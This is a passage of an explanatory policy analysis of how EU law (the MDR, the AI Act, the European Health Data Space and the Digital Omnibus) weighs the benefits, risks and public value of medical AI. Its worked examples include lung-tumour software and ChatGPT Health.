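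Neither was talking about PLUTO, but its score, a number between -1 and 1, may look more objective than a slogan and so make better advertising. They also didn't conclude that the AI Act should weigh benefits. Klinger found the Act's risk-based approach promising because companies that must deal with the harm they cause have to give some thought to the public interest.

### What a regulator would have to add

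El-Sayed and colleagues imagine public bodies giving priority to data requests with high public value, and regulators refusing licences to projects with negative public value. They acknowledge that making PLUTO mandatory may require new laws. Prainsack told ICT&health that she would start with the European Health Data Space, the EU's new framework for sharing health data, and assess every use of data under it for purposes other than the patient's own treatment.

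To apply PLUTO to AI systems, a regulator would first have to decide what to assess. PLUTO covers one use of data, but an AI system can involve several. The supplier of the emergency-call software trains it on recordings of old calls, and the fire brigade then runs it on new ones. The supplier might have poor safeguards even if the brigade's are good. Some dangers have little to do with data, such as a dispatcher trusting the ranking too much to listen to the caller. The questionnaire would therefore need questions about accuracy and human oversight. The technical documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems could help to answer them.

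The regulator would also need evidence of benefit, such as a trial comparing response times with and without the software. This evidence is often missing before a product is in use, so the first assessment would have to be provisional, with another after about a year. Koesten and colleagues agree that a regulator would need to audit the answers. Prainsack and colleagues suggest asking large companies for more detailed documentation and requiring less proof from small ones. This would spare small companies some paperwork, but their software can just as easily send a fire engine to the wrong house.

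Finally, the regulator would have to fix the weights, at least within each sector, and set limits on harm that no number of points could offset. A company that lost its licence because of its score would probably sue. The regulator would then have to justify the weights in court, including why care for the environment is worth five points and an ethics expert on the risk assessment team is worth four.

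## Does EU law already weigh the benefits of medical AI?

Prainsack and Forgó published their commentary in a medical journal, but medicine is the field where their objection is hardest to defend. EU law already requires makers of medical devices to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, and it treats diagnostic software as a device. However, this requirement covers only the benefits of using the device, not who can afford it, who profits from it, or whether the money spent on it would do more good elsewhere.

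### One tool under two laws

Suppose a company wants to sell software that looks for early lung tumours in chest X-rays. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 (MDR) applies because the company intends the software for diagnosis. The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause death or serious harm. From class IIa upwards, an outside assessor called a notified body must check the device before sale, and this requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act too.

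The AI Act adds duties the MDR does not spell out, for instance on training data and human oversight. If nearly all the X-rays used for training came from men, the company would have to look for the resulting bias and correct it. For medical devices, these duties start on 2 August 2028, under the amending law that the European Parliament and Council of the EU passed in July 2026. Until then, the MDR is the main law regulating these devices.

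### What counts as a benefit?

Annex I of the MDR requires that a device's risks be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient. This weighing, called the benefit-risk determination, assumes that people use the device as the manufacturer intended. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found that the draft AI Act lacked this step. The benefit-risk determination also limits the duty to reduce risks, because a manufacturer need not add a safety measure that would make the overall balance worse.

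The evidence comes from a clinical evaluation. The company writes a plan that states which patients the software is for, what clinical benefits it should bring, and how to judge whether the balance of benefits and risks is acceptable. It then reviews the scientific literature and any clinical studies of the software, and considers what alternatives patients already have. Sometimes existing studies are enough, so the company does not need a new trial. The notified body reviews the evaluation, and the company must keep collecting clinical data after the software goes on sale.

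Suppose that among 10,000 patients, radiologists find 40 early tumours working alone and 50 with the software. With the software, 100 more healthy people also get a CT scan, which exposes them to radiation and probably causes them weeks of fear. Under the MDR, the company has to argue that finding the 10 extra tumours justifies the 100 extra scans. Under the AI Act alone, it would only have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. So for diagnostic tools, the abstract's criticism that the AI Act considers risks without benefits is accurate, but it gives a misleading picture of EU law as a whole.

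The MDR's definition of benefit is fairly narrow, though. Article 2 defines a clinical benefit as a positive impact on a person's health, shown by meaningful and measurable outcomes, or a positive impact on patient management or public health. Outcomes related to diagnosis count, so a company may be able to show a benefit largely by showing that its device is accurate. But an accurate diagnosis doesn't always help the patient. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause problems, and finding them can lead to unnecessary surgery. A careful clinical evaluation would count this as a harm, but the company may not know how often it happens until years after the device is sold.

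The mention of public health brings the definition closer to Prainsack's idea of public value. A company could use this wording to argue, for example, that its software helps a national screening programme. But the company does not have to show any benefit beyond the patients it names.

### An accurate tool that few hospitals can afford

Now suppose the software costs €150,000 a year, and only 10 of a country's 50 hospitals can afford it. Those 10 are large city hospitals that already have plenty of radiologists. The other 40 serve poorer and more rural areas, where a second check on scans would help most.

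The software would probably pass the benefit-risk determination, and the result would be the same if all 50 hospitals bought it, because price is not part of the calculation. It could also meet the AI Act's requirements. The Act's data rules would help a group for whom the software is less accurate, but not a group that never gets to use it.

Because its benefits would not reach the poorer areas, the software would score lower on Prainsack's test than on the MDR's. It would not necessarily fail, because finding cancer is a widely shared goal and the patients of the 40 hospitals would be no worse off unless the software drew money or staff away from them. Under data solidarity, the software's low risk would make it Type A if its benefit still counts as high, and a government would subsidise it. Otherwise it would be Type B, and a government would let it go ahead but take a share of the profit.

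Neither answer would justify keeping the software off the market. A ban would leave tumours undetected in the 10 hospitals without helping patients in the other 40. The sensible remedies are for the state to buy a national licence or negotiate a lower price. Those decisions belong to a health ministry, not to the notified body that checks the software.

Health ministries already have a method for such decisions, called health technology assessment. Assessors compare a treatment or device with what the health system already uses, and often with what else the money could buy. They might find that €150,000 a year would save more lives if a hospital spent it on two more radiographers. They can also consider ethical and social effects, such as the gap between city and rural patients.

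The EU plays a small part in this. Under a regulation that has applied since January 2025, member states jointly carry out clinical assessments of some health technologies. These assessments compare a product's effectiveness and safety with those of the alternatives. Each country still considers costs and ethics and reaches the overall verdict itself. Whether a device includes AI software is one of the criteria for selecting it. But a device is eligible only if an EU expert panel has given an opinion on its clinical evaluation. That procedure mainly covers high-risk implants and devices that deliver medicines into the body, so the lung software would normally not qualify.

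So EU law does not include the wider assessment Prainsack wants, but it allows national authorities to do it. They may not do it for a given device, since countries differ a lot in how many devices they assess. A hospital can also often buy software without waiting for a report.

### Forgó's chest X-ray

Forgó gave Rudolphina an example of a benefit that regulators could easily overlook. A patient with a nasty cough must trust a doctor to decide whether to order an X-ray, without knowing how willing that doctor is to take risks. In his example, nine out of ten coughs are harmless, so a doctor who sends everyone home will miss the tenth, while one who X-rays everyone exposes nine people to radiation unnecessarily. Forgó imagined an AI system that patients could set to their own attitude to risk, so that one would be sent for an X-ray whenever there was doubt and another only when a problem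 was likely. He considered this gain in autonomy one of AI's greatest potential benefits.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a company would have trouble getting credit for an AI system that adapts its advice to how much risk each patient accepts. Two patients with the same cough could get opposite advice, and each could be getting the right advice for them. Clinical outcomes would not show this benefit, since a patient who accepts more risk may end up slightly less healthy and still be glad of the choice. The company could perhaps present the system as an improvement in patient management, but a system that gives everyone the same advice would be easier to sell.

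But one patient's autonomy can burden other people. If cautious patients always get an X-ray, others wait longer, and in a public health system everyone pays. EU radiation protection law already addresses part of this problem. A 2013 directive requires medical exposures to show a sufficient net benefit, weighing the benefits to the individual and to society against the harm the radiation might do. A practitioner must also justify each exposure, so a patient's settings could not decide the matter alone. The directive helps Prainsack's side of the argument because it shows that EU lawmakers can write benefits to society into a safety rule.

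### Apps and chatbots

Many health products are not medical devices under the MDR. Its recitals exclude lifestyle and well-being software, as well as general-purpose software, even when people use it in healthcare. A sleep app sold for relaxation therefore needs no clinical evaluation, but one sold for diagnosing sleep apnoea does. As under the AI Act, the rules that apply depend partly on how the maker describes the product, so makers can avoid much regulation by wording their marketing carefully.

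*Solidarity or Segregation* (Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues, 2026), which Prainsack co-wrote, examines ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI launched in January 2026. It connects a chatbot to a user's medical records and data from fitness and nutrition apps. When the paper was written, OpenAI did not offer the service in the European Economic Area, partly because of strict data protection rules, so the paper focuses on the United States. OpenAI says the service is not meant to replace clinicians. In the EU, that statement would help keep the service outside the MDR, but an authority might well decide that the MDR applies, because explaining a person's own test results comes close to a medical purpose.

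The main concern in the paper is a "solidarity gap", the difference between the ideal of sharing healthcare costs and benefits and how unevenly people actually share them. A chatbot can make an unmet need look met. A person who can't afford a daily medicine might ask what happens after one missed dose, get a correct and reassuring answer, and start skipping doses. Politicians might then feel less pressure to pay for clinics. A benefit-risk determination would not easily capture this harm, because the chatbot may have answered every question correctly.

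Barnhart and colleagues present much of this as a prediction, but they have firmer evidence on emergencies. They cite a test in *Nature Medicine* in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies, for example by telling people with a dangerous complication of diabetes to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. They want nobody to use ChatGPT Health for triage until it reaches a set level of accuracy. This demand is sound, but a regulator could impose it as an ordinary safety requirement without any theory of solidarity.

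Their wider proposals do depend on solidarity. They would judge such services by whether unmet needs fall, and would levy the companies to fund public healthcare. They also recommend PLUTO, but do not report a score for ChatGPT Health. A score would be interesting because PLUTO rewards benefits for marginalised groups, and people without a doctor may both gain the most from a chatbot and face the most danger from it. For them, the fair comparison is often between a chatbot and no advice at all. Seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, according to OpenAI figures that the paper cites.

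### Who benefits from health data?

The company with the lung software needs X-rays to train it. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, will make these easier to get. *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space* (van Drumpt, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) explains that hospitals and other data holders must share health data for secondary use if certain conditions are met. The company applies for a permit from a public body called a health data access body. It may have to pay fees to cover the cost of handling the request and preparing the data. Most of the rules on secondary use apply from March 2029.

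Prainsack told ICT&health that the regulation makes access easier, including for private companies, but "says very little about how commercial benefits will be shared". She wants a public value assessment for every secondary use, and she wants citizens' representatives to help monitor data users. Companies might also develop products jointly with public institutions and in return offer lower prices or open access to the results.

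The regulation's own lists support her only in part. Article 53 sets out the permitted purposes, which include public health, official statistics, teaching and scientific research. Research may include product development and the training of algorithms for medical devices, but it must aim to benefit people such as patients, health professionals or health administrators. Article 54 prohibits several uses:

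- decisions that harm people on the basis of their health data;
- worse terms for jobs, insurance or loans;
- advertising and marketing;
- the development of harmful products, such as tobacco or services designed to be addictive;
- activities that conflict with ethical rules in national law.

This goes further than the AI Act. The permitted purposes include an intended benefit, and the prohibited ones resemble what Prainsack would call Type D. But a company can easily state a beneficial aim. Developing the lung software clearly qualifies as training an algorithm for patients' benefit, so the company could use scans from all 50 hospitals and then sell to the 10 that can pay. Patients at the other 40 would have contributed to a product they can't use. Neither list contains a rule about prices or profits. Data users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing their work, which helps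 other researchers more than it helps a small hospital.

Other experts share Prainsack's worry. Van Drumpt and colleagues interviewed 16 experts on the European Health Data Space between November 2024 and February 2025. One feared that people would "pay twice", first with their data and then for expensive medicines. Others thought that patients might hide information from their doctors, or avoid care, if they expected companies to see their records. The system was not yet running, and 16 interviews can show which problems experts expect but not how common they will be. Some interviewees also worried about too much regulation, and a public value assessment for every permit would add to it. A short assessment for most requests and a full one for large commercial projects would be easier to defend.

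### Would removing the overlap help?

Device makers complain instead that the two laws make them do the same work twice. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The MDR already requires its maker to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety throughout the product's life. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check.

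The European Parliament largely took the industry's side in the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that postponed the high-risk duties. It wanted to move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. Health Action International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, objected in its policy brief *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the duties that give it meaning. It argued that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close this gap, and warned that the move would delay safeguards for AI that hospitals already use.

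The Council wanted to keep requirements under both laws, and its position prevailed, as MedTech Europe told its members. Parliament gave final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). Machinery was exempted from overlapping rules, but medical devices were not. As a compromise, the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties for a product if the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection, according to recital 5 of the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

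The dispute has since moved to device law. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of the MDR, which it said would reduce burdens on manufacturers. The reform would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes. Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and its changes largely retain the original proposal, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The same day, the German testing association TÜV-Verband, whose members earn money from independent checks, warned that fewer such checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. For now, the Act's safeguards still cover AI devices in law, but the duties don't start until August 2028.

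A company shouldn't have to write two risk management files for the same risk of missing a tumour. But the MDR concentrates on whether a device is safe and works, and van Kolfschooten and colleagues reasonably argue that relying on it could reduce attention to fundamental rights and weaken oversight in clinics. Hannah van Kolfschooten also co-wrote the Health Action International brief, so the two assessments are not independent. Letting the Commission remove a duty only where protection is equivalent seems the better approach, if the Commission uses that power. Raposo is less hopeful in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus brought mostly cosmetic changes and more time.

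Removing the overlap would address only half of Prainsack and Forgó's warning, the half about hindered technology. If the company with the lung software saved €100,000 on paperwork, it might lower its price a little, and perhaps 12 hospitals would buy the software instead of 10, but nobody would have to consider the other 38. The MDR would still require a benefit-risk determination, so the reform would add no new assessment of benefits. It might also remove some protection against bias.

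### Rights for individual patients

The Danish ethicist Thomas Ploug has proposed giving rights to individual patients instead. He and the bioethicist Søren Holm have argued that patients should be able to refuse diagnosis by AI and contest its results. To contest a result, a patient would need to know what data the system used, how biased and how accurate it might be, and how the software and the doctor divided the work.

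The AI Act offers patients little of this. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only when the system is high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. A rejected job applicant can therefore ask what part hiring software played, but a patient whose tumour the lung software missed has no such right under Article 86. Data protection law and national laws on patients' rights may fill some of the gap.

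The rights Ploug proposes would help patients who distrust the software or suffer from its mistakes, though someone who refuses an accurate tool may get a worse diagnosis. These rights would not help people whose hospital can't afford the software. Prainsack told ICT&health that individual consent is an important safeguard but doesn't change the difference in economic and political power between patients and the organisations that use their data.
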